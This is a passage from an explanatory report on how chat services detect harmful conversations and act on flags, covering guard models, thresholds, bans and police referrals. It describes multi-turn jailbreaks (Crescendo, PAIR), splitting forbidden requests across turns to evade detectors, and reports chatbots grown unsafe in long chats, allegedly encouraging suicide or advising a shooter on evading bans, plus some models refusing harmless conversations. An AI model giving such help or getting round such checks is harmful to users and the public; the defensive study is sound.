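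- In fiction and role play, a threat can belong to the story. A user who types "Hand over the pearls or I'll sink your ship" is probably playing a pirate.
- Users sometimes state a purpose or an age. "Which cocktails are easy to make?" is a different question if the user has mentioned being 14.
- The service has a purpose of its own. "How much sedative can I give a spaniel?" is routine on a service for vets and odd on one that sells shoes.
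- The chatbot's reply can turn a harmless request into a harmful exchange. "How do I keep next door's cat off my vegetables?" is fine if the chatbot suggests a sprinkler, but not if it suggests poison.

Context can make a harmless sentence offensive. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one person says that they work at a gas station and the other replies, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station". The reply is an insult in this conversation, though the sentence on its own only expresses an ambition.

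Context can also make a toxic-looking message harmless. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a post that reads "Keep the hell out". A moderator who hadn't seen the previous post would probably call it toxic, but that post asked for a film title containing "hell out".

### Human labels with and without context

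The first measurements of how often context matters come from online comments. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. Three people in each group rated every comment. The two groups' labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the context labeled nine of these toxic and four harmless.

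The 5.2% understates the effect because few of the comments were toxic. The group that saw the context labelled 16 comments toxic, and the group that didn't see it had labelled nine of those harmless. A detector trained on the labels made without context would have learned the wrong label for more than half of the toxic comments. Some of the 13 changes could be ordinary disagreement, though, because two groups that both rated the comments without context would also have differed on a few. The study didn't compare two such groups.

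The researchers then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them with context, and trained detectors that used the previous comment in various ways. None performed consistently better with it. Perspective's AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.819 when the researchers put the previous comment before the one being scored, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic, so each test split contained about 30, few enough that the experiment could easily miss a real improvement.

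Xenos and colleagues used a larger sample, 10,000 posts from Civil Comments. Ten people had already rated each post without context, and five new people rated it alongside the previous post. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of posts. With context, the share of raters who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts and rose for 9.6%. Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the 2020 study, but in that study context raised the number of toxic labels.

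The number of raters may explain part of the fall. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of objecting to a mildly rude post, with or without context. At least one of ten raters will object 65% of the time, but at least one of five will object only 41% of the time. Many posts would therefore drop from a small score to zero even if context had no effect.

Both studies suggest that context changes the label of about one comment in twenty. The figure for chatbot messages is probably higher, because chatbot users often send follow-ups such as "make it longer" that mean nothing alone. It is also hard to get annotators to use more context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowdworkers the whole preceding discussion, the crowdworkers tended to ignore it. The researchers went back to showing one previous comment and, to make sure people read it, asked whether it was more or less toxic than the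 comment being rated.

### Early work on dialogue

To collect abuse that depends on context, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook AI showed crowdworkers part of a friendly conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive message that two detectors would classify as safe. The detectors read only the new message. In an earlier task without a conversation, workers had beaten the detectors an average of 1.6 times out of five by the third round. With a conversation to refer to, they averaged 2.89, even though they faced an improved detector. Their messages were also shorter, since the conversation supplied part of the insult.

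The researchers collected 3,000 of these messages, added nine times as many harmless ones, and trained detectors with and without the preceding conversation.

| Detector | F1 without context (%) | F1 with context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, with history and new message marked separately | 59.0 | 66.4 |

fastText averages the words it reads, so the extra text drowned out the message it was supposed to judge. BERT improved, and improved most when its input marked where the history ended and the new message began. The gain of 7.4 points is larger than an operator should expect on ordinary traffic, because the workers had deliberately written messages that look harmless alone. This also explains why Pavlopoulos and colleagues saw no clear gain a year later. Their comments were a random sample, and few of them depended on context.

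Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, moved from conversations between people to conversations with chatbots. They asked crowdworkers to talk naturally to a chatbot while trying to make it say something offensive. The resulting 5,784 conversations contain about 79,000 messages. Around 40% of the messages are offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. The researchers trained a detector to judge each message given the conversation before it. If the detector flagged the user's message or the chatbot's draft reply, the chatbot gave a stock answer or changed the subject. This system was safer than ones built on existing detectors, but the new detector also had new training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to context alone.

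### Stated purposes and personal circumstances

More recent studies test context that describes the user or the setting. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful-looking request with descriptions of two situations, one in which answering would be safe and one in which it would not. The descriptions follow contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it and in what setting. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark has 450 requests, and about 21 crowdworkers judged each request in each situation.

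Context changed people's judgements (p < 0.0001). With roughly 19,000 judgements, even a small effect would reach that level, so the p-value is weak evidence of how large the effect was. Seven language models from 2023 and 2024 agreed with the human majority on between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the items. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between commercial models and human judgements when the context was safe.

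In CASE-Bench the situation is given as fact, but a chat service usually has only the user's word for it. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied what happens when users explain themselves. They started from 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a public figure on social media for a marketing course. They simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 chat models and scored how fully each model provided the harmless information the user wanted. They also scored harm from 1 to 5, using the most harmful reply in each conversation. The table gives the range of the models' average scores.

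| Stage | Wanted information provided (%) | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 10.5–37.6 | 1.3–2.8 |
| After follow-ups that explain nothing | 15.3–49.6 | 1.7–3.3 |
| After at least one innocent explanation | 37.0–75.2 | 2.1–3.9 |

Users got much more of what they needed by explaining than by repeating the request or complaining. Explanations also raised the harm score more, and for some models it came close to 4, the score at which the researchers counted a reply as harmful. The simulated users were all honest by design. On a real service, a detector that accepted every stated purpose would pass harmful requests with invented excuses, while one that ignored stated purposes would repeatedly flag users like the marketing student.

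Facts about the user can also make an answer less safe. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) had raters score the safety of identical replies to requests for personal advice, with or without knowing the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the rating dropped from 5 out of 7 to 3 when raters knew the circumstances. A detector that sees only the request and the reply also lacks this information about the user.

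### Two graders in MUSE

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for attacking chat models and grading their replies, and reports a comparison that seems to show detectors failing on longer conversations. The platform's grader, GPT-5.2, sorts each reply into one of five classes, ranging from full compliance with the harmful request, through partial compliance, to refusal or no usable answer. To check the grader, the researchers also graded some of the same replies with the guard model WildGuard, which gives only a yes or no.

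They compared the two under a hard criterion, which counts only full compliance as harmful, and a soft criterion, which also counts partial compliance. They report both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance figures below follow from the other numbers in the paper.

| Replies | Criterion | Agreement (%) | Chance agreement (%) | Kappa |
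|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn (1,175) | Hard | 98.3 | about 95 | 0.65 |
| Single-turn (1,175) | Soft | 97.3 | about 94 | 0.56 |
| Multi-turn (290) | Hard | 62.1 | about 47 | 0.28 |
| Multi-turn (290) | Soft | 77.9 | about 53 | 0.53 |

Much of the 98.3% agreement could arise by chance. The chat models refused nearly all the single-turn requests, so chance alone would give about 95%. A kappa of 0.65 means that the graders achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. In the multi-turn sample they achieved little more than a quarter. Agreement did fall between the two samples, but the change in raw agreement also reflects the change in how many replies were harmful.

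Kappa hardly changes between the two samples under the soft criterion. Most of the fall under the hard criterion therefore comes from partial answers, which were rare in the single-turn tests and common in the attacks. WildGuard tends to count partial answers as harmful, but under the hard criterion they are not harmful. WildGuard flagged 59% of the multi-turn replies and GPT-5.2 judged 35% fully compliant, so the two had to disagree on at least 24% of replies, and they disagreed on 37.9%.

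Both graders read only the attacker's original goal and one reply, even when that reply came late in a conversation, so the comparison can't show how context affects a detector. The multi-turn replies were harder to grade for other reasons, such as fictional framing. Isolating the effect of context would require grading the same replies with and without the earlier turns. Agreement between the graders also doesn't show that either was right. On 140 replies that people had also labelled, WildGuard's kappa with the human labels was 0.44 under the soft criterion. Two people who labelled 50 replies had a kappa of 0.69 with each other.

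### Guard models on whole conversations

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* gave detectors the full conversation. Three of them (Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest Qwen3Guard, and GPT-4o-mini with a grading prompt) separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly on the paper's synthetic benchmark.

On conversations with human-written messages, Llama Guard's AUROC fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. The researchers' own detector, trained only on synthetic conversations, scored 0.919. The test had 750 harmful conversations from CoSafe, a set of attacks that refer back to earlier turns, and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT. Each conversation had three user messages.

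Qwen3Guard's score shows that a small guard model can tell the attack prompts from the ShareGPT conversations, but it doesn't show that the model needed the conversation history. The two groups differ in subject and style, so a detector that read only the last message might have done as well. Llama Guard was given the same text and did much worse, so access to the conversation isn't enough.

The full CoSafe dataset has a worse problem. Every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has one, so counting turns gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The researchers matched the lengths for this reason. A high score on a multi-turn benchmark means little until someone checks how well a detector could do with length alone and with the final message alone.

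### Harm that builds up slowly

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* also gives a definition of slow harm. A conversation qualifies if it breaks the policy as a whole, and if

g(tᵢ) < τ for every turn i, but G(tᵢ | earlier turns) ≥ θ for at least one turn

Here g is the score of a turn read alone, and its threshold is τ. G is the score of the same turn read with its history, and its threshold is θ. A user might, for instance, split a request for forbidden instructions into innocent-looking questions, or collect harmless facts about a person until together they reveal a home address.

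Under this definition, the prevalence of slow harm depends on the detector. If a better detector flagged one of the questions in isolation, the conversation would no longer count as slow harm. Any prevalence figure therefore needs to be reported with the detector and threshold used.

The researchers tried to detect harm that builds up gradually from three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the chatbot has become less likely to refuse. A weighted sum of the three reached an AUROC of only about 0.60 on the reworded version of their benchmark. The first signal would be especially unreliable on real traffic, where people change the subject for innocent reasons. For example, one WildChat user's conversation moved from feeling depressed to PHP code.

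Chat models become less safe over long adversarial conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that three open-weight models gave mostly safe replies on the first turn, but the share of safe replies fell as low as 15% on later turns. The tests covered only two harmful objectives. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on text and images, describes models that answer early harmless questions correctly and then fail to adjust when the conversation escalates. Some also become too cautious in harmless conversations.

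Some of this decline can come from repeated attempts alone, without a gradual build-up. In MUSE, direct requests drew full compliance 3.1% of the time. Crescendo, an attack that escalates within one conversation over as many as ten turns, succeeded in 28.5% of runs. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request up to ten times and sends each version with no history, succeeded in 74.8%. A detector that follows a single conversation would not connect PAIR's attempts, so an operator would have to look across conversations from the same account.

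### Do toxic users get toxic replies?

Yan and colleagues tested whether chatbots' replies tend to be more toxic in conversations where users' messages are more toxic. For each conversation in ShareChat, they averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and, separately, those of the chatbot's replies. They then correlated the two averages using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, and Pearson's, which compares the scores themselves.

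| Platform | Spearman, Detoxify | Spearman, OpenAI | Pearson, Detoxify | Pearson, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Claude | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Gemini | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Grok | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The Spearman correlations are fairly strong, from 0.45 to 0.66, but most conversations contain nothing toxic, so much of the ranking depends on differences between very low scores. Pearson's correlation gives more weight to conversations with high scores. With Detoxify, it is only about 0.3 for ChatGPT and Gemini, which means that the users' scores account for about 9% of the variation in the chatbot's scores.

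Yan and colleagues write that more toxic users "elicit" more toxic replies. This is plausible and fits what Schneider and colleagues found when they read conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. But the correlation doesn't establish that toxic users cause toxic replies, because averaging over a conversation removes the order of the messages. The averages would be the same whether the user or the chatbot swore first.

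The subject of a conversation can also raise both scores, even if neither side provokes the other. If a user asks for a summary of a crime report, the question and the answer will both contain violent words. The same detector also scored both sides, so any word or language it rates as too toxic raises both averages. A stronger test would send a chatbot the same request in polite and hostile wording and compare the replies.

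### How much of the conversation to score

An operator's four main options are to have the detector read each message alone, each prompt with its reply, a sliding window of recent turns, or the whole conversation so far. The table compares how much text the detector has to process under each option, based on ShareChat's average of 1,250 tokens per turn. The reply accounts for nearly 90% of those tokens. The detector runs after every message in the first row and after every turn in the others.

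| What the detector reads | Tokens over 10 turns | Tokens over 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 12,500 | 62,500 |
| Each prompt with its reply | 12,500 | 62,500 |
| The last three turns | 33,750 | 183,750 |
| The whole conversation so far | 68,750 | 1,593,750 |

If a guard model rereads the whole conversation for each new message, the total computation grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. A model that stores its calculations for earlier text can avoid most of the repetition, and probes avoid almost all of it. Shortening the history also reduces computation, and *Defensive M2S* (2026) does this by training guard models on compressed conversations. However, compression may drop the detail that made a later message harmful.

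Scoring each message alone is the fastest option for prompts, since the detector can decide before the chatbot starts to answer, but it misses insults like the one about the gas station and raises false alarms on lines from a story. False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag almost 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations and about 40% of those with 50 turns. Real errors cluster, so the actual rates would be lower.

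A detector given both the prompt and the reply can identify harm in the answer, such as dangerous advice in response to an innocent question, and can also identify refusals. This helps mainly with judging the exchange, since adding replies barely improved the detection of toxic prompts in ToxicChat. But checking the whole reply before showing it causes a delay. Replies in ShareChat took an average of 18.4 seconds on ChatGPT and 24.6 seconds on Grok. If those times cover the whole reply, users would wait about that long for the first word. A service could instead score the reply while the chatbot writes it, which some versions of Qwen3Guard can do, or show the reply first and remove it later if it is flagged.

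A sliding window of recent turns lets a detector interpret follow-ups such as "now make it meaner" with a moderate amount of computation, and can run before the chatbot replies. Its errors come from missing earlier turns. With a three-turn window, a detector checking the tenth turn of an adventure game doesn't have the turn where the user set up the story, so it may flag a pirate's threat. It also can't detect a jailbreak pasted in at the start, or connect two halves of a forbidden request that are five turns apart.

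A detector that reads the whole conversation has the best chance of catching harm that builds over many messages, but it also has to process the most irrelevant text. It can miss one bad passage in a long chat. A harmful request that the chatbot refused earlier can keep the conversation flagged after the user has moved on. Length itself can cause false alarms, as it did with the probes that Google's researchers had trained on short prompts. Even a correct flag may leave a moderator searching through dozens of messages for the reason. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) notes that existing work doesn't locate the parts of a conversation that made it unsafe.

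Operators can combine these options. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict, from a post alone, whether seeing the previous post would change people's judgement of it. The model reached an AUROC of 0.80, so a service could score every message on its own and fetch the history only for those that seem to depend on it. This would still miss harm that builds up gradually over messages that each look complete and harmless.

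To catch harm that builds slowly, a service could also score the whole conversation every ten turns. Over 50 turns this takes 187,500 tokens, about the same as running a three-turn window after every turn. But if a conversation turns harmful just after a check, it can continue for nearly ten more turns before the next one.

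## How do chat services act on what their detectors flag?

A chat service can respond to a flag by refusing one request, ending the conversation, suspending the user or calling the police. A wrong flag does far more damage if it leads to a police call than if it leads to one refused request. Services therefore usually run more than one detector, and often have a person review the flag, before they take severe action.

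### OpenAI's detector in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the model behind OpenAI's moderation API and was published a few months before ChatGPT's release. The model scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. Separate scores let an operator choose a different action for each category. A service might permit erotica but block all sexual content involving minors, which it couldn't do with a single score for sexual content.

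The severe categories were rare. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, so 100,000 random prompts would contain about 40 examples of self-harm and 17 of hateful threats. To find more, the researchers labelled a mix of random messages from OpenAI's traffic, messages the current model scored highly, and messages it scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain. For rare categories, this mix contained up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling.

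Models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic, where prompts were much longer and often included worked examples for the language model to imitate. Public data helped to train an early version of the detector, but adding it later could make the detector worse.

Markov and colleagues took the text in the test set that OpenAI released with the paper from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models, not from this traffic. Ilin and colleagues describe the set as collected partly through active learning, but that seems to fit OpenAI's training data instead. The OpenAI Moderation set is therefore a curated dataset, and guard models' low scores on it are not evidence about real users' messages. Of the six prompt sets that Liu and colleagues compare, only ToxicChat contains real traffic.

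### A message's route through the system

OpenAI's current system has many more parts. The company's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists, user reports and human review. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so it finds copies but not new material. The classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The company also uses Safer, a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation.

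Neither document gives the share of traffic that reaches each stage. At the rates Anthropic's researchers reported for their weapons classifiers, a service with ten million messages a day would send 550,000 (5.5%) from the first-stage probe to a second classifier and block 5,000 (0.05%).

Running the second classifier only on messages the probe flags saves money. Even if that classifier is as expensive to run as the chatbot, it adds only about 5.5% to the bill. But it can correct only the probe's false alarms, not its misses. If the probe catches 95% of harmful messages and the second classifier confirms 90% of those, the system catches only 85.5%. Operators therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage, since the user never notices them.

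Suppose a user types, "Write a letter that will frighten my ex-wife into dropping the court case." A lightweight detector gives this a middling score because the wording is calm. A stronger one that also processes the earlier turns identifies a request for a threat, so the chatbot refuses. Most users face no further action. But if this user spends the next week asking where the ex-wife parks and when she leaves work, each question may not score highly on its own, and only a system that tracks the account over time will detect the pattern.

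A company has more difficulty following an account when its model runs inside other people's products. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) asks developers to attach a safety identifier for each user to their requests, which can help OpenAI detect abuse. The guidance also tells developers to give users a visible way to report harmful content and to send the reports to a monitored queue.

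### From a refusal to the police

The mildest action is to change the answer. The chatbot can refuse, or the service can pass the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with some biology questions. Earlier chats can also affect the answer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a change of this kind on 30 October 2026. If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more careful with information that could be misused.

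A service can also interrupt the user. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user appears to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

OpenAI uses human reviewers for the most serious cases. Its post *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reads the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt others. The team can ban accounts, and it may contact the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It can instead alert a parent if a teenager's account is linked to the parent's. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked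 off*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI extended these alerts to violations of its rules on violence.

| Action | When OpenAI uses it | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | Recent chats show warning signs of violence | The user gets a less useful answer, perhaps without knowing why |
| Ending the chat | The user seems fixated on violence | The user loses the conversation |
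| Warning and 24-hour pause | The user tries to find child sexual abuse material | The user faces a grave accusation and loses access for a day |
| Human review | The user seems to be planning to hurt somebody | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Ban | Reviewers decide that the account should close | The user loses the account |
| Referral to the police | Reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to others | Police may question an innocent person |

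### Why each action needs its own threshold

Let p be the probability that a flag is correct, L the loss that an action would prevent if the flag is correct, and C the cost of taking that action against a harmless user. Acting is worthwhile if the expected benefit pL exceeds the expected cost (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

If answering a harmful request is four times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the service should refuse whenever the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 20%. A ban harms an innocent user much more than a refusal does, and it may prevent little additional harm, because a determined user can open another account. If wrongly banning a user is nine times as bad as failing to ban one who made a harmful request, the service should ban only when that probability exceeds 90%.

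A more drastic action doesn't always need a higher threshold. If failing to report a planned attack is 99 times as bad as reporting an innocent person, the formula gives a threshold of 1% for calling the police, and up to 99 of every 100 people reported could be innocent. Many people would reject that outcome, and rejecting it amounts to giving C a higher value. Police time is also limited.

A detector's score usually isn't a probability, so a service has to learn from labelled traffic how often flags at a given score are correct.

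The next table shows the workload on a hypothetical service with ten million messages a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are harmful. Each moderator spends six hours a day reviewing messages, at two minutes per message, and can therefore check 180 a day.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Moderators needed to check every flag |
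|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% | 9,500 | 199,800 | 4.5% | 1,163 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 9,990 | 44.5% | 100 |
| High | 50% | 0.002% | 5,000 | 200 | 96.2% | 29 |

At the low threshold, almost every flag is wrong, so the service can use the flags only to choose messages for a second detector. If that detector keeps 90% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones, 18,540 messages remain, and 8,550 of them are harmful. The service then has about as many messages to review as with the medium threshold alone, but catches 550 more harmful ones a day.

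At the medium threshold, automatic refusals would block one harmless message in a thousand, which many services would accept. Automatic bans would be much worse, because the service would ban about 10,000 innocent users a day if every false alarm came from a different person.

Even the high threshold is far too loose for automatic reports to the police, because it would produce 200 false reports a day, or 73,000 a year. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Human reviewers have to reject nearly everything the detector flags to bring reports down to a similar number.

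A "three strikes" rule would eventually catch many ordinary heavy users unless strikes expired. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm and an 8% chance of three or more. But errors cluster around particular subjects, so a crime novelist could get three false alarms in an afternoon.

### OpenAI's child-safety measures

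OpenAI introduced a graduated response to searches for child sexual abuse material on 16 November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When a user tries to find such material, ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences and points the person towards help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

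The approach assumes that a warning can discourage some people from offending further. Two independent academics evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, but the announcement's summary doesn't include their results.

A victim of abuse may use many of the same words as an offender, so a detector that reads messages one at a time could confuse the two. It would be cruel to warn and suspend a child who has just told a chatbot about being abused. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned the Tech Coalition, an industry group, to produce guidance on responding to such disclosures.

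At the same time, OpenAI released an image classifier that other organisations can use for free. It looks for new abusive images, which hash-matching can't find, and indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. In OpenAI's test on user uploads, it would have flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19%, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that images flagged by the new tool were about twice as likely to be abusive.

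Early users of the classifier reported different kinds of results. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Some of the other 28% could be abuse material that was already known. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children.

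None of these figures would justify reporting people automatically. Organisations that want the classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report them to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, a free tool that does both.

### When a flag did not lead to enough action

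In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the California parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that the company never stopped the conversations. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him towards help. If the parents are right about the flags, a detector with higher recall would have made little difference, because the dispute is about what the company should have done with the flags it already had.

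The best action in such a case isn't obvious. Ending the chat may leave a suicidal person alone, and calling the police may frighten others out of talking about their feelings. Continuing the chat is also risky because, as OpenAI has acknowledged, its safeguards can weaken in long conversations (CADE, *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). In June 2026, a Canadian mother filed another lawsuit, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026).

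Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested ChatGPT's teen safeguards in 2026. The chatbot did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm, but the system failed to notify parents during conversations about suicide, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether the detector missed the conversations or flagged them without triggering an alert. An operator could find out from its logs, which matters because the two faults need different fixes.

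In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them pupils at the local secondary school. The attack raised the question of when a company should report a user to the police. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding "another account ban", which implies that OpenAI had banned the attacker at least once.

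British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations but failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised publicly, but the province says in its lawsuit that the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised. The attacker had played out the scenario with ChatGPT dozens of times, according to documents filed in a federal lawsuit in December 2026 and reported in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*.

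The deaths are established, but the claims about the chats remain allegations. The most vivid account of the chats appeared in the magazine Mother Jones. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) points out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the reporter was still waiting for answers from OpenAI when Canada's government said the article raised "serious questions".

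If OpenAI did ban the account, the detector worked and the service acted on its flag. But a ban protects the service more than the public, because the company loses sight of a person it has just judged dangerous, and that person can return under another name. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* addressed both problems. The company may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and its criteria for police referrals can cover users who never mention a target, a method and a time together.

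Looser criteria will catch more real plans, but also more people who are angry, grieving or writing a thriller. Because attacks are so rare, even a careful reviewer would refer many people who were never going to hurt anyone. Knowing how one case ended makes its warning signs look clearer than they were among thousands of similar conversations. Still, the users a company considers dangerous enough to ban are a small group, and it could have a specialist review each of their cases again.

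OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't show whether the looser criteria made a difference, because the company gave no earlier figure to compare it with.

### Harms that standard detectors don't cover

Some failures are never flagged for action because the detector's policy doesn't cover them. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported chatbot incidents and collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot had caused trouble for the organisation running it. They also made a safe version of each by rewriting only the chatbot's replies.

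Many of the failures in *RealHarm* contain no offensive words. In one, Meta's BlenderBot calls a Dutch politician a terrorist. In another, an Amazon assistant asks whether it can help with anything else, the customer says yes, and the assistant says goodbye. False or invented information was the most common problem, appearing in more than a third of the incidents. Deliberate abuse by users caused only 15% of them.

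The researchers ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models on both sets. The table shows some of the results. Le Jeune and colleagues calculated their "false positive rates" as a share of all flags, so the last column instead shows false alarms as a share of the 68 safe conversations.

| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (%) | Safe versions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
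| Perspective | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard with a jailbreak detector | 42.6 | 17.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| Granite Guardian | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| LLM Guard | 76.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.7 | 7.4 |

OpenAI's API caught only eight of the 68 failures (11.8%), largely because its policy doesn't cover false statements or useless customer service. That rate therefore doesn't measure how well the API applies its policy. LLM Guard, which combines several models and rules, caught 52 failures but also flagged more than half of the safe versions.

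The language models did best, but they were given RealHarm's own list of harms and could read the whole conversation, while the older detectors applied their own policies and mostly read single messages. This result is good evidence for writing a policy that fits the service. It doesn't show that the language models would find insults or dangerous requests better than a specialised detector.

The false-alarm figures may understate the real rate. A system with no false alarms in 68 conversations could still have a true rate of up to about 4%, which would mean hundreds of thousands of false alarms a day on the imaginary service. For systems that can't read whole conversations, the researchers checked only the chatbot's messages in the safe set, so the test didn't measure false alarms on users' messages.

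RealHarm contains only failures that became public, and people are more likely to share a screenshot of a rude chatbot than of a subtly wrong answer about tax. The researchers advise against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. It is mainly useful to operators as a list of things to add to their policies. An airline might need a rule against promising refunds that it doesn't offer, which no general-purpose toxicity detector will include.

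One of the transcripts also shows a weakness in stopping a reply halfway. A user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot what destructive acts its "shadow self" might enjoy, and the chatbot replied with a short refusal. The user then asked about an answer that had appeared and vanished before it was complete. When the user rephrased the question as a hypothetical, the chatbot listed acts such as hacking websites and spreading propaganda. Users who see a partial answer disappear learn that the chatbot will produce it, which encourages them to try again.

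### The cost of blocking too much

False refusals usually delay a user by a few seconds, but some groups get far more of them than others. An early version of OpenAI's detector classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues reduced this bias by adding 69,000 synthetic examples, in which the same insulting sentences described either groups of people or objects such as a black blanket. The added examples also made the detector more accurate overall, raising its AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

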